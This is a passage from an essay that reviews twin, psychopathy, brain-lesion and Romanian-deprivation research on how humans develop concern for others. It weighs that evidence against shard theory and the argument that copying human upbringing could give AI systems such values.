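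These results don't show that adversity is the experience responsible. Tomlinson and colleagues did not measure trauma, and a father who was equally violent to both twins would normally add to the shared environment estimate (C) rather than the nonshared one (E). Some of the increase in E could also be measurement error, if mothers find it harder to judge how much an anxious child cares about others.

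A treatment trial that Tomlinson and colleagues cite is another reason to take the distinction seriously. Researchers trained the parents of callous children in a programme adapted for these children. Both types benefited, but the anxious children improved faster during treatment and lost their gains sooner afterwards. At least some callousness can therefore change when parents behave differently, though the change may not last.

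### Miller's critique of shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory treats the mind as close to a blank slate, even though almost every psychological trait that researchers can measure reliably is heritable, including political and religious attitudes. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits and usually little effect of the shared environment.

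Miller also thought shard theory was wrong about when genes have their effect. If genes only set up the rewards before birth and experience then takes over, heritability should fall as children grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He also cited a study in which prosocial behaviour became more heritable between ages 2 and 7, though the TEDS figures for callousness show no clear rise between 7 and 16. Brain-imaging studies also show that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, which shard theory describes as mostly learned.

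Pope was surprised that anyone thought he believed the mind is a blank slate. He replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values, and that it doesn't predict any particular heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner had earlier given the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution almost certainly didn't build in a circuit for algebra. Genes may instead affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. Another commenter pointed out that playing basketball seems to be heritable too, perhaps mostly because height is.

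Byrnes wasn't surprised that heritability rises with age, reasoning that people need time to find what suits their innate rewards. For example, a girl's innate rewards might make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but a sheltered childhood might never expose her to any. By adulthood she has read more and met more people, so she is much more likely to have come across such ideas and taken to them. Her identical twin would tend to do the same, even in another town. The rewards also change as the body matures, as when sex drive increases at puberty.

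He also answered that genes can lay out the cortex's large-scale wiring and still leave the detailed connections to learning. Similarly, engineers designing an image-recognition network decide which layers connect to which, but the network can't recognise anything until they train it.

Miller also rejected Pope and Turner's argument that the genome can't locate learned concepts in the brain, which they had applied to the fear of death as well. He replied that evolution doesn't need to locate anything; it keeps whichever genetic variants lead to useful behaviour, which is how it produced spines and retinas. Turner agreed that evolution has shaped people's behaviour in this way, but asked what, during development, connects a learned concept like death to the innate circuitry for fear.

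Miller's best point was a comparison with the lungs, which grow properly only in air of roughly the right composition. The genome depends on that air being there, but it would be odd to say that the lungs learn their structure from it. The genome could depend in the same way on children having parents, siblings and playmates. If so, part of what looks like general learning is a specialised programme that needs a normal childhood, and someone who copied only the rewards and the learning rule would leave some of it out.

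### Why heritability doesn't settle the argument

Suppose the girl with the baby brother had been born with a weaker reward for seeing a smile. She would find his laugh less rewarding, so she would go to the cot less often, hear him laugh less and end up caring less about him. An identical twin would inherit the same weak reward, but a fraternal twin might not. A twin study of such families would find that concern for a baby brother was highly heritable, although nobody had inherited any concern for him in particular. Miller's figures are therefore compatible with shard theory, but they don't support it, because the twin correlations would be just as high if genes produced the concern more directly.

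Adoption studies come a little closer to testing the mechanism because they include a step between genes and callousness. A fearless toddler may have a weak innate punishment signal. If so, shard theory would roughly predict the path from a fearless birth mother to a fearless toddler and then to a callous one. Takahashi and colleagues also mention emerging evidence that infants at risk of callousness differ in how they attend to people and respond to their emotions. This fits better with Byrnes's view that some innate rewards are specifically social. Still, the adoption studies measure temperament rather than reward, and fearlessness could affect what children learn in other ways.

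Heritability also doesn't measure how many children come to care about others. In TEDS, seven-year-olds averaged about 3 out of a possible 14, so most mothers described their children as fairly caring. If every child's score were five points higher, the average would be 8 and the children would look much more callous, but the twin correlations and the estimates of A, C and E would not change. A heritability of 66% could therefore occur in a population where nearly everyone cares about others or in one where hardly anyone does.

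For a similar reason, a small C doesn't show that upbringing hardly matters. Twin studies compare families within one population at one time. Nearly all the TEDS children had somebody to feed them, talk to them and send them to school, so the study couldn't detect what those things contributed. Samples like this include almost no children who spent their early years in severely depriving institutions. They also can't show how a culture shapes its members' values, as one of Miller's critics pointed out, because all the families compared belong to the same culture. A developer who chooses an AI system's rewards and training data is changing things that vary little or not at all between the families in these studies.

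## Laboratory experiments on psychopathy

The girl in the earlier example comes to care about her baby brother because his laughter and crying affect her, she learns from that, and she notices them even when she is busy. Psychologists have proposed that psychopathy comes from a fault in the innate signal, in learning from it, or in attention. They have tested these ideas mostly on prisoners and on children with conduct problems, using electric shocks, small sums of money, photographs of faces and brain scanners.

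Each explanation of psychopathy has different implications for the argument from human upbringing. If psychopaths lack an innate signal that makes other people's distress unpleasant, a child can learn normally from all her other rewards and still grow up callous, so anyone copying the human process would have to supply that signal. A fault in learning would be more encouraging for AI developers, because a machine may learn from its rewards more efficiently than people do. If the problem is attention, a mind with the right rewards and learning rule could still develop little concern for others because it concentrates too narrowly on its current goal.

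### Distress as a punishment

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people are born with a *violence inhibition mechanism*. He borrowed the idea from research on animals such as dogs, which tend to break off a fight when the loser makes a gesture of submission. Blair suggested that a frightened or tearful face similarly interrupts what people are doing and makes them feel bad before they have had time to think.

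Suppose the girl, at three, bites her brother to get a toy back. He screams, which sets off the mechanism, so she lets go and feels awful. She learns to associate that feeling with biting, and after a few such episodes, the mere thought of biting him is unpleasant enough to stop her. As she gets better at imagining what other people feel, the thought of their distress also sets off the mechanism, and she comes to dislike harmful acts she has never committed. To a girl born without the mechanism, the scream would be just a loud noise, and she would keep the toy. Her parents could punish her for biting, but she might learn only to avoid biting while they were watching.

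This is ordinary reinforcement learning with one extra reward signal. The signal is about as simple as the ones Pope has in mind, but it responds specifically to other people. Byrnes thinks some innate drives must do the same.

If Blair is right, psychopaths might be bad at recognising distress. Researchers have often tested this by asking people to name the emotion in a photograph of a face. Abigail Marsh and Blair pooled such studies in 2008. According to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, they found that antisocial people were worse than others at recognising sadness and especially fear. But psychopathic people did no worse than other antisocial people, so this weakness can't explain why psychopaths are unusually callous.

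Later results have been mixed. A meta-analysis by Wilson, Juodis and Porter found only weak deficits among psychopaths, and these extended to happy faces. *Difficulties in facial emotion recognition* (2022) likewise found that people with more psychopathic traits were less accurate at recognizing every emotion, including those unrelated to distress. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (2024) compared the reaction times of 21 psychopathic offenders and 43 other offenders. The data were about five times more likely if the emotion shown affected both groups in the same way than if it affected them differently.

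Naming emotions is a poor test of Blair's mechanism anyway, because a confidence trickster may see that his victim is frightened and not mind. Measuring how people react to distress is more informative, and here the evidence is better. In 1997 Blair and colleagues found that pictures of people in distress raised psychopathic prisoners' skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating, less than other prisoners'. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) also cites several studies in which psychopaths had weaker brain responses to pictures of people in pain. But it points out that participants in these studies only had to look at the pictures, so the psychopaths may be able to respond more strongly than they did.

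### Learning when to hold back

A passive-avoidance task tests whether someone can learn not to do things that lead to punishment. In one version, a line drawing appears on a screen for about a second. If the player presses a button, she sees that she has won or lost 100 points. If she doesn't press, a plain cross appears and her score stays the same. Four of the eight drawings win points and four lose them, and she can find out which is which only by pressing. She sees all eight drawings in each of eight rounds, in a new random order each time. If she loses points by pressing for a drawing of a dresser, she should not press when that drawing appears again.

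Finger and colleagues (2011), in *Disrupted Reinforcement Signaling in the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Caudate in Youths*, gave this task to 30 youths in a brain scanner. Fifteen had many psychopathic traits and a diagnosis of conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder, which cover persistent aggression, rule-breaking or defiance. The other 15 were healthy. In the first round, when everyone was guessing, the two groups pressed for 3.31 and 3.65 of the four losing drawings. In later rounds, the youths with psychopathic traits pressed for an average of 1.15. The published figure for the healthy youths is 0.05, but this is probably a misprint, because the reported test statistic fits a figure of about 0.65. If so, the groups differed by about half a mistake per round. The youths with psychopathic traits had learned most of the task, but less thoroughly than the healthy youths.

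People learn from *prediction errors*, the differences between the reward they expect and the one they get. These errors are largest the first time a drawing wins or loses points, because the player doesn't yet know what to expect. The scans showed that in that round, two regions that help the brain learn from prediction errors, the orbitofrontal cortex and the caudate, responded less in the youths with psychopathic traits than in other youths. Their orbitofrontal cortex also responded less when they won points, but about as much as other youths' when they lost points. Finger and colleagues conclude that weak responses to prediction errors slow down learning about which actions are rewarded.

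That would mean psychopathic youths register punishments but learn too little from them. A second *Annual Research Review*, on decision making in young people's mental disorders, provides some support for this. It reports that adolescents with conduct disorder are worse at learning which events predict something unpleasant, although their bodies react normally to the unpleasant thing itself in most studies and more weakly in some. In one study, children who were worse at this kind of learning at age 3 committed more crime as adults. This is valuable because the difference in learning came long before the crimes, but criminals aren't necessarily callous.

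Research on adults started with fear. In 1957 David Lykken repeatedly sounded a buzzer before giving people an electric shock. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) recounts that psychopaths sweated less than other people while they waited for the shock. Lykken concluded that psychopaths feel little fear, and many later experiments supported his conclusion. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, the prisoners with the highest psychopathy scores had weak or absent bodily responses to faces that the experiment was meant to make frightening, especially the emotionally coldest prisoners. Yet the men whose bodies reacted least rated those faces as more unpleasant. They had apparently learned which faces signalled something bad, even if some were only giving the answer they thought a normal person would give.

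*Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* found a larger difference in psychopaths than in other people between the amygdala's responses to a danger signal and to a safety signal. The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in responses to threats. Psychopaths with little anxiety learned to fear the danger signal, while those with a lot of anxiety had weaker bodily responses. This is hard to explain with the low-fear theory, under which the primary, low-anxiety psychopaths should be the fearless ones.

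A general difficulty in learning from punishment would also explain recklessness better than coldness. We would expect someone with this difficulty to keep losing money, burning his hand and annoying people he needs. The cold, orderly office manager who has never been in trouble doesn't fit that description. He has evidently learned a great deal from rewards and punishments, but perhaps not from other people's distress.

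### Attention

Another result is hard to explain as poor learning. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 male prisoners a passive-avoidance task for money. Some could win money by pressing at the right time and lose it by pressing at the wrong time. Among these prisoners, psychopaths pressed at the wrong time more often than non-psychopaths. But in a version where prisoners could only avoid losing money, psychopaths did as well as the others.

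So psychopaths could learn from punishment when it was the main thing on their minds. Joseph Newman came to think that they have trouble shifting their attention from a goal to anything else that matters, including danger or someone else's feelings. Finger's task offered points to win, so the extra mistakes there could also have come from a focus on winning instead of a weak ability to learn, though this doesn't explain the brain responses as easily.

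Newman's group tested the idea by measuring startle. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are expecting a shock, so the size of the blink measures their fear. In a 2010 experiment with 125 prisoners, psychopaths blinked as hard as other prisoners when told to watch for the danger signal, but less hard when told to watch for something else. *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman, 2011) reports an experiment with 87 more prisoners, in which psychopaths were less afraid only if they were already concentrating on something else when the danger signal appeared.

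Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2013), in *The interplay of attention and emotion*, repeated the procedure in a mobile scanner at a Wisconsin prison. On each trial the prisoner saw a red or green box and an upper- or lower-case letter N. A red box meant that he might get a shock at the ankle, and one trial in five with a red box ended with one. In some blocks of trials he had to report the colour of the box, and in others the case of the letter. The thing he had to report came on screen a fifth of a second before or after the other, which gives four conditions:

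| The prisoner has to report | What appears first | Did psychopaths' amygdalas respond less to threat than other prisoners'? |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | The letter | Yes |
| The letter | The box | No |
| The box | The box | No |
| The box | The letter | No |

The 24 psychopaths had weaker amygdala responses to the threat than the 25 other prisoners, but only when the men were already attending to the letter before the box appeared. In that condition, the psychopaths also had more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex that help people stay focused. The more active these areas were in a psychopath, the less his amygdala responded to the threat. Larson and colleagues argue that psychopaths can feel fear but concentrate so hard on the task that they miss the warning.

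But the scans are weaker evidence than the table suggests. In the condition that matters most, the other prisoners' amygdalas responded almost equally to red and green boxes (−0.023 and −0.022 on the scanner's scale), so they didn't show the fear response that psychopaths supposedly lacked. The groups differed because psychopaths' amygdalas responded less to red boxes than to green ones. Larson and colleagues reply that other researchers have found weak amygdala responses in tasks like this, and that the same procedure gave nearly identical group differences when researchers measured startle blinks. That is a fair answer, but it means the blinks are better evidence for the attention account than the scans are.

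The attention account also has difficulty explaining some of what psychopaths do. A man who threatens someone to get her money is looking at her, and his plan relies on her fear. Perhaps he is focused on the money and notices her fear only as a sign that the threat is working. But a theory that psychopaths overlook such signals then has to explain why he can use her fear so well without being much bothered by it.

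### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues ran a similar test of empathy instead of fear, described in the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013). Participants lay in a scanner and watched films of one person's hand touching another's. The touches were affectionate, rejecting, painful or neutral. Participants then watched the films again while trying to feel what the people in them felt. Finally, an experimenter touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to identify the brain regions each person used to feel such touches first-hand.

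On the first viewing, these regions were less active in the 18 psychopathic offenders than in the 26 people in the comparison group. When both groups tried to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. The researchers concluded that psychopaths can empathise but don't do so automatically. Other researchers found much the same in the 2018 study of upregulation. Offenders with high psychopathy scores had weaker brain responses when they just looked at unpleasant pictures, but when the experimenters asked them to increase those responses, they could do so as other offenders did.

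*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* warns that Meffert's findings are purely neural, so their interpretation is somewhat speculative. A man who tries to imagine a hand being slapped may activate the same brain regions as other people without feeling concern for the person slapped. The instructed viewing also came second, by which time the comparison group may have found the films less interesting.

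In another experiment, the difference remained even when the task required empathy. PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* (2021) describes a study where offenders had to work out what another person was feeling. Psychopathic offenders showed less activity in the insula and orbitofrontal cortex, which are involved in empathy and emotion, but only when the feeling was fear. This fits Blair's emphasis on distress better than a general failure of attention, although Blair's emphasis doesn't explain why sadness made no difference.

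Even if psychopaths can empathise when asked to, that may not tell us why they are callous. The study of upregulation suggests that they may be less motivated to respond. Someone who doesn't care about strangers has little reason to imagine their feelings, so psychopaths' failure to empathise spontaneously could be a result of their callousness rather than its cause. Experiments can't easily separate the two in adults, because by then psychopaths have had decades of practice at ignoring people.

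Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brains, too, can respond fairly normally to others' experiences when instructions encourage it, but not otherwise. Autistic people are not usually callous, so if their spontaneous responses are weak in the same way, that weakness alone can't be enough to make someone a psychopath.

### How reliable the brain studies are

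Many accounts of psychopathy describe a distinctive brain with an underactive or shrunken amygdala. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, collected the original studies that used scans to compare the structure of psychopaths' brains with other people's, and checked them against the reviews that summarised them. The reviews cited a significantly smaller share of findings of no difference than the original studies had reported.

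Reviews of brain research on psychopathy can leave out null results even when the original studies reported them, which Jalava and colleagues call coding bias. Suppose a team measures forty brain regions and finds a difference in three. If a reviewer lists only those three, and other reviewers do the same with other studies, readers will see a long list of abnormalities and never learn about the hundreds of comparisons that found no difference. Jalava and colleagues worry most about this bias where people use the research to make practical decisions. Courts, for example, may hear that a defendant has a psychopath's brain.

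Their analysis covers brain structure, so it doesn't directly discredit the experiments on brain activity. But those experiments also produce many measurements per study, and their results conflict. Larson and colleagues list some studies in which psychopaths' amygdalas responded less than other people's and others in which they responded more. They conclude that there is no reliable amygdala deficit. In *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy*, women with high psychopathy scores did not show a significantly weaker amygdala response to scenes of people harming each other, although their amygdala activity was less closely coordinated with that of other regions.

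The samples are also small. With 15 people in each group, as in Finger's study, even a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or larger, which is very large for psychology. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate its size. Ten of Finger's 15 youths with psychopathic traits also had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the study had no comparison group with ADHD alone. In Larson's study, the psychopaths scored higher than the other prisoners on every part of the checklist, so the study can't show whether the result is related to coldness or to impulsivity.

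Pooling studies increases the sample size, which makes researchers much less likely to mistake chance for a real difference. PsyPost's *Youth with conduct problems may have diminished activity in brain areas* reports on an analysis by Kathryn Berluti and colleagues of 21 studies in which young people looked at emotional images in a brain scanner. The studies included 606 people with conduct problems and 459 without, and those with conduct problems may have had less activity in areas linked to empathy and social learning. The analysis can't make up for what the original studies left out, and it doesn't settle how callous children differ from other badly behaved children. According to *Reward Processing in Children With Disruptive Behavior Disorders and Callous-Unemotional Traits*, research on how callous children process rewards is sparse and its results are mixed.

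The startle experiments and the money tasks don't depend on brain scans, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to them. But they measure fear and caution, and nobody has shown that a deficit in either makes people indifferent to others.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Blair thought his mechanism also teaches children the difference between moral and conventional rules. Researchers test this by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting and pulling hair would still be wrong. On Blair's account, children learn that hitting is wrong from the victim's distress, which the teacher's permission doesn't reduce.

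A child without the mechanism should therefore treat hitting as one more rule that a teacher can change. In 1995 Blair gave the task to a small group of psychopathic offenders. They did fail to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, but they tended to treat both kinds as moral, saying that every act was wrong whatever the authorities said. Perhaps they wanted to sound reformed, since prisoners have good reason to.

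Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to rule this out by giving 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task, which makes it harder to give answers that merely sound good. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that total psychopathy scores were unrelated to performance. This is stronger evidence than Blair's because the sample was larger and the method dealt with the most obvious problem in his study.

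Other experiments suggest that psychopathic traits affect what people would do more than what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found this with moral dilemmas, though earlier studies of dilemmas had contradicted each other. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's, so their moral knowledge may not be entirely normal.

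*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles when they should test how people judge acts that cause distress. Someone could reason his way to the usual answer, as in a geometry test. This makes results from these dilemmas weaker evidence that psychopaths understand morality as other people do, but they still show that many psychopaths can tell which acts other people condemn.

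That counts against the idea that psychopaths are simply poor learners. A prisoner who knows that hitting would be wrong even if a guard allowed it has learned a subtle distinction from the people around him, without much of the concern that usually goes with it. A missing or weak response to other people's distress would most easily explain this combination. Attention could also explain it if, as a child, he was usually too focused on his goal to notice that he was hurting someone. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to follow children from infancy and measure both what they notice and how much it bothers them, before they are old enough to know what the experimenter wants to hear.

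## Early brain injury and severe deprivation

Researchers cannot ethically damage a baby's brain or take her from her parents to see whether she still grows up to care about people. They have instead followed into adulthood some children with brain damage from accidents or tumours, and some who lived in the orphanages of communist Romania. The brain-injured children had attentive parents, while the Romanian children received very little care but had, as far as anyone knows, ordinary brains at birth.

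### Two patients injured in infancy

In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults with early damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. The first was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, and nobody noticed anything odd until she was three, when punishment had little effect on her. She went on to steal from her family and other children, lie constantly and attack people. At 14 she entered the first of several treatment centres. She became pregnant at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

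The second patient, a man of 23, had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. His problems were milder at first. By nine he lacked motivation and had occasional explosive outbursts. After leaving school he ran up debts, stole, sometimes assaulted people and fathered a child he did nothing for. Like the first patient, he showed no guilt.

Both patients had normal intelligence, stable middle-class homes, well-adjusted siblings, and college-educated parents who gave them a great deal of time. But when the neurologists asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, both reasoned mostly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do.

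They also played a card game with four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100 and each card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a fine. After fines, ten cards from A or B lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D gain $250. Healthy players gradually switch to C and D and start to sweat slightly before choosing a risky card. The two patients kept choosing A and B and never developed this warning response, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally.

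The Iowa neurologists had also studied more than 25 people who suffered damage to the same part of the brain in adulthood. These people make bad decisions and do as badly at the card game as the two patients injured early in life, but they rarely steal or attack anyone, and their decisions mostly hurt themselves. They can still explain how people ought to behave, which those two patients couldn't do, perhaps because they had never learned it.

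The neurologists compared the early patients to psychopaths, with some reservations. The patients' aggression was impulsive, and their attempts to cover up what they had done were childishly transparent. Their poor moral reasoning is another difference, since many psychopathic prisoners know which acts other people condemn. (The tests aren't the same, though, and explaining a moral judgment is harder than making one.)

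### Injuries at different ages

Evidence from two patients could easily mislead, because a child who loses part of her frontal lobe and grows up kind is unlikely to become a published case. A group study is better if it selects people for their injury instead of their conduct. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) tried to do this in *Arrested development* by recruiting patients from a neurological registry who had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the prefrontal cortex, while growing up.

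The participants answered yes or no to 50 hypothetical questions about what they would do. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014), patients with early damage endorsed selfish acts, such as harming an annoying boss, more often than any other group. Those injured before age five endorsed the most, followed by those injured during their school years. People injured as adults rejected nearly all such acts, as healthy people did. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also found the selfish pattern in psychopaths.

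Early damage did not distort every moral judgment, since the early patients answered much like other people when asked whether to lie to protect others from physical harm. They seem to have cared somewhat about others' welfare but given it too little weight against their own. They may also have been franker than healthy people, some of whom might be willing to lie on a CV but not to admit it to a researcher.

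Taber-Thomas and colleagues think the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps children learn that selfish acts feel bad, for example when they grab a toy and another child protests. Someone who loses the region at 40 would already have learned this. Damage in adulthood can still affect moral judgement, however. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) found that six patients with such damage were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several.

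### Brain lesions and crime

Some people become criminals after brain damage outside the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature and found 17 patients whose crimes either began after a brain lesion or stopped when doctors treated it. Twelve had committed violent crimes. In at least seven, the lesion reached neither region.

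To find out what the lesions had in common, the researchers used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest. For each lesion, they looked for regions whose activity rose and fell with activity at the lesion site in the healthy brains. Such regions probably work together, so damage to one may disturb the others. All 17 lesion sites were linked in this way to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. They found almost the same pattern in 23 more patients for whom it was less clear that the lesion came before the crimes.

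The lesions were also linked to regions active when people make moral decisions, judge what things are worth or work out what someone else is thinking, but not to those active during empathy. This limits the study's value as evidence about callousness, since a man may start stealing after a stroke because he has become bad at judging consequences, while still caring about his family as much as before.

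The study also has weaknesses as evidence about crime. Nobody tested the patients' moral decisions or measured their brain activity. The psychiatrist Seena Fazel pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour* that doctors tend to publish such cases only when a lesion and a crime go together. Graeme Fairchild, a psychologist, added that people who drive drunk or get into fights are more likely to injure their heads. Fairchild's point applies less to tumours.

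Most people with brain injuries don't become criminals. Darby and colleagues cite rates of violence or crime of about 9% after traumatic brain injury and 14% after frontal lobe injury. The rate reaches 57% in some studies of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, but that figure includes shoplifting and traffic violations. Even among people who become aggressive, the location of the injury doesn't fully determine who commits crimes. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (2026) identified 47 aggressive patients whose lesions fell in a network much like the one linked to crime, and 22 of them had no reported crimes.

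### What a lesion can show

The Iowa patients' behaviour has at least two possible explanations. The damaged region may normally produce an innate distress signal like the one Blair proposed. Or the signal may come from the subcortex, where shard theory places the innate rewards, and the damaged region may be needed to learn from it. In the second case, the damage would prevent learning without removing the signal, just as blindness from birth prevents a child from learning to read print without removing any drive to read.

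The card game results favour the second explanation, because the patients failed to learn from losing their own play money, and learning from that requires no concern for anyone else. Their normal reaction to the loud noise suggests that at least one innate signal still worked. Nobody recorded how such patients reacted to a crying child before they had learned much about crying, though that would be more informative.

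*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested adults' learning for themselves separately from their learning for others. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In some rounds the points became money for the player, in others money for an anonymous stranger, and in the rest they were worth nothing.

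The researchers assumed that players update their expectations by a simple rule:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

If a player expects 50 points from a symbol and gets 100, her prediction error is 50. With a learning rate of 0.4, her expectation rises to 70. With a rate of 0.1, it rises only to 55, and she will take longer to discover which symbol is better.

The experiment compared 28 patients with ventromedial damage to 21 people with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. It compared how accurately people chose for the stranger with how accurately they chose when nobody benefited. On this measure, the patients did worse than both other groups, and they learned less from wins. People usually do better when playing for themselves, but this advantage was smaller in the patients. Damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small part of the region,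 specifically disrupted learning for the stranger. Yet the patients rated their own empathy about as highly as the other groups rated theirs.

This is some evidence that part of the brain's learning machinery is specialised for other people's rewards. It doesn't show that the specialisation is innate, because these patients all grew up with intact brains and could have acquired it. They may also have cared less about the stranger's winnings and so paid less attention to them.

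The Iowa neurologists also observed that children who lose the entire left half of the cortex in infancy, including the usual language areas, seem to end up with milder problems in language than the two patients had in social behaviour. This matters more for the argument from human upbringing, because if any healthy piece of cortex could learn concern for others from a few rewards, the rest of the patients' brains should have compensated better. The damaged areas may have connections to the reward system that no other area can replace. But it's hard to compare the severity of a language problem with that of a social one, and the comparison relies on only two patients.

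### The Romanian adoptees

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children adopted by families in England between 1990 and 1992, after up to 43 months of severe deprivation in institutions. It compared them with 52 children born and adopted in the UK who had never been deprived. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that most of the Romanian children entered institutions in the first weeks of life, so early that an obvious disability is unlikely to have been the reason they were placed there. *Do natural experiments have an important future in the study of mental disorders?* adds that almost no children left the institutions until the regime fell in 1989, so healthier children had not left earlier.

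Time in an institution made a large difference, but the risk didn't rise steadily from the first month. Children who had spent less than six months there later had no more difficulties than the British adoptees, and almost all the additional risk was among those who had stayed longer. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers compared children on either side of six months. Children who had been deprived for longer were also older when they were adopted, so it is hard to separate the effect of long deprivation from the effect of missing a parent at a particular age.

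Many of the difficulties lasted into adulthood, including symptoms resembling autism and ADHD, emotional problems, and disinhibited social engagement (treating strangers with the familiarity most children reserve for people they know). But the researchers found no lasting cognitive impairment.

*The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that 26 of the 101 children with more than six months of deprivation had the autism-like pattern in childhood. The other 75, about three-quarters, did not, though they had not necessarily recovered completely and could still be inattentive or anxious. Most of the children therefore avoided one of the most severe social outcomes, despite a start far worse than almost anything in the twin studies.

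Callousness isn't on the list of lasting difficulties either. A boy who goes off happily with a stranger has learned something unusual about people, but he may still care about them.

### A randomised trial of foster care

The adoption study can't completely rule out that the children who stayed longer differed in some other way. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project largely avoids this problem because it assigned children to foster care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions at an average age of 22 months, after excluding those with genetic syndromes or fetal alcohol syndrome. They drew names from a hat to decide who would stay and who would go to foster families the researchers had trained. They compared both groups with 72 children who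 had always lived with their own families.

This trial tests whether foster care can repair the effects of deprivation, since both randomised groups had already suffered it. It probably underestimates how much foster care can help, because the researchers didn't stop children in the other group from leaving institutions, and many later went to families.

The review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* describes how Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues compared the children at age 12. Average scores for callous-unemotional traits did not differ significantly between children assigned to foster care and those assigned to stay in institutions. But the children assigned to stay in institutions were 7.2 times more likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness. Foster care also had stronger effects in boys than in girls.

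The ratio may be less impressive than it sounds. If each group had 60 children, with one high scorer in foster care and seven in the other group, the ratio would be 7, but two more high scorers in foster care would reduce it to about 2.3. The result still matters, because foster care could protect a small number of vulnerable children without changing the average much. However, caregivers rated the children, so some of the difference could come from who did the rating.

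Boys in the trial whose caregivers had responded more to their distress at 42 months tended to be less callous at age 12. This responsiveness accounted for part of the effect of foster care, but the caregivers' warmth did not. Perhaps a boy whose crying brings comfort learns that distress matters and that people are worth attending to. However, the researchers randomised foster care, not responsiveness, and some boys may have been easier to comfort from the start.

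Later help may be less effective, though the evidence is limited. The same review describes a trial in which a six-week compassion course did not significantly reduce callousness among teenagers in foster care. Six weeks of classes is far less help than years with a foster family, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about whether the teenagers were too old to change.

### How much care is needed

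Two children with brain injuries grew up with little apparent empathy despite having devoted parents, while their siblings turned out well, which suggests that good care isn't always enough. The Bucharest trial suggests that very poor care makes severe callousness more likely, even in children with no known brain disorder. Concern for others seems to depend on both working brain circuits and adequate care, but the evidence that it needs a lot of care is weak. Children who spent up to six months in terrible institutions did about as well as other adoptees once they had families. Even after nearly two years of deprivation, the children who stayed in Bucharest's institutions were not significantly more callous on average than those who went to foster families.

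Comparing these cases does not show that the process tolerates missing care better than damaged circuits. The two Iowa patients became known because they had turned out badly, whereas the Romanian studies included children however they turned out. Deprivation may also damage the circuits. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression and social problems* uses data from the Bucharest trial to link deprivation to poorer learning about which things go together. Some of the harm could therefore come from a weaker ability to learn, as well as from having less kindness to learn from.

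These results are consistent with both Byrnes's and Miller's views. The similar averages in Bucharest fit Byrnes's doubt that parents are what makes children kind. The higher rate of severe callousness among the children who stayed fits Miller's view that the genome depends on a normal childhood. But even those children had other children around them and staff who fed them, so the trial can't show how much concern for others would develop in a child who had no human company.

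## Experiments on helping and moral preference in infants

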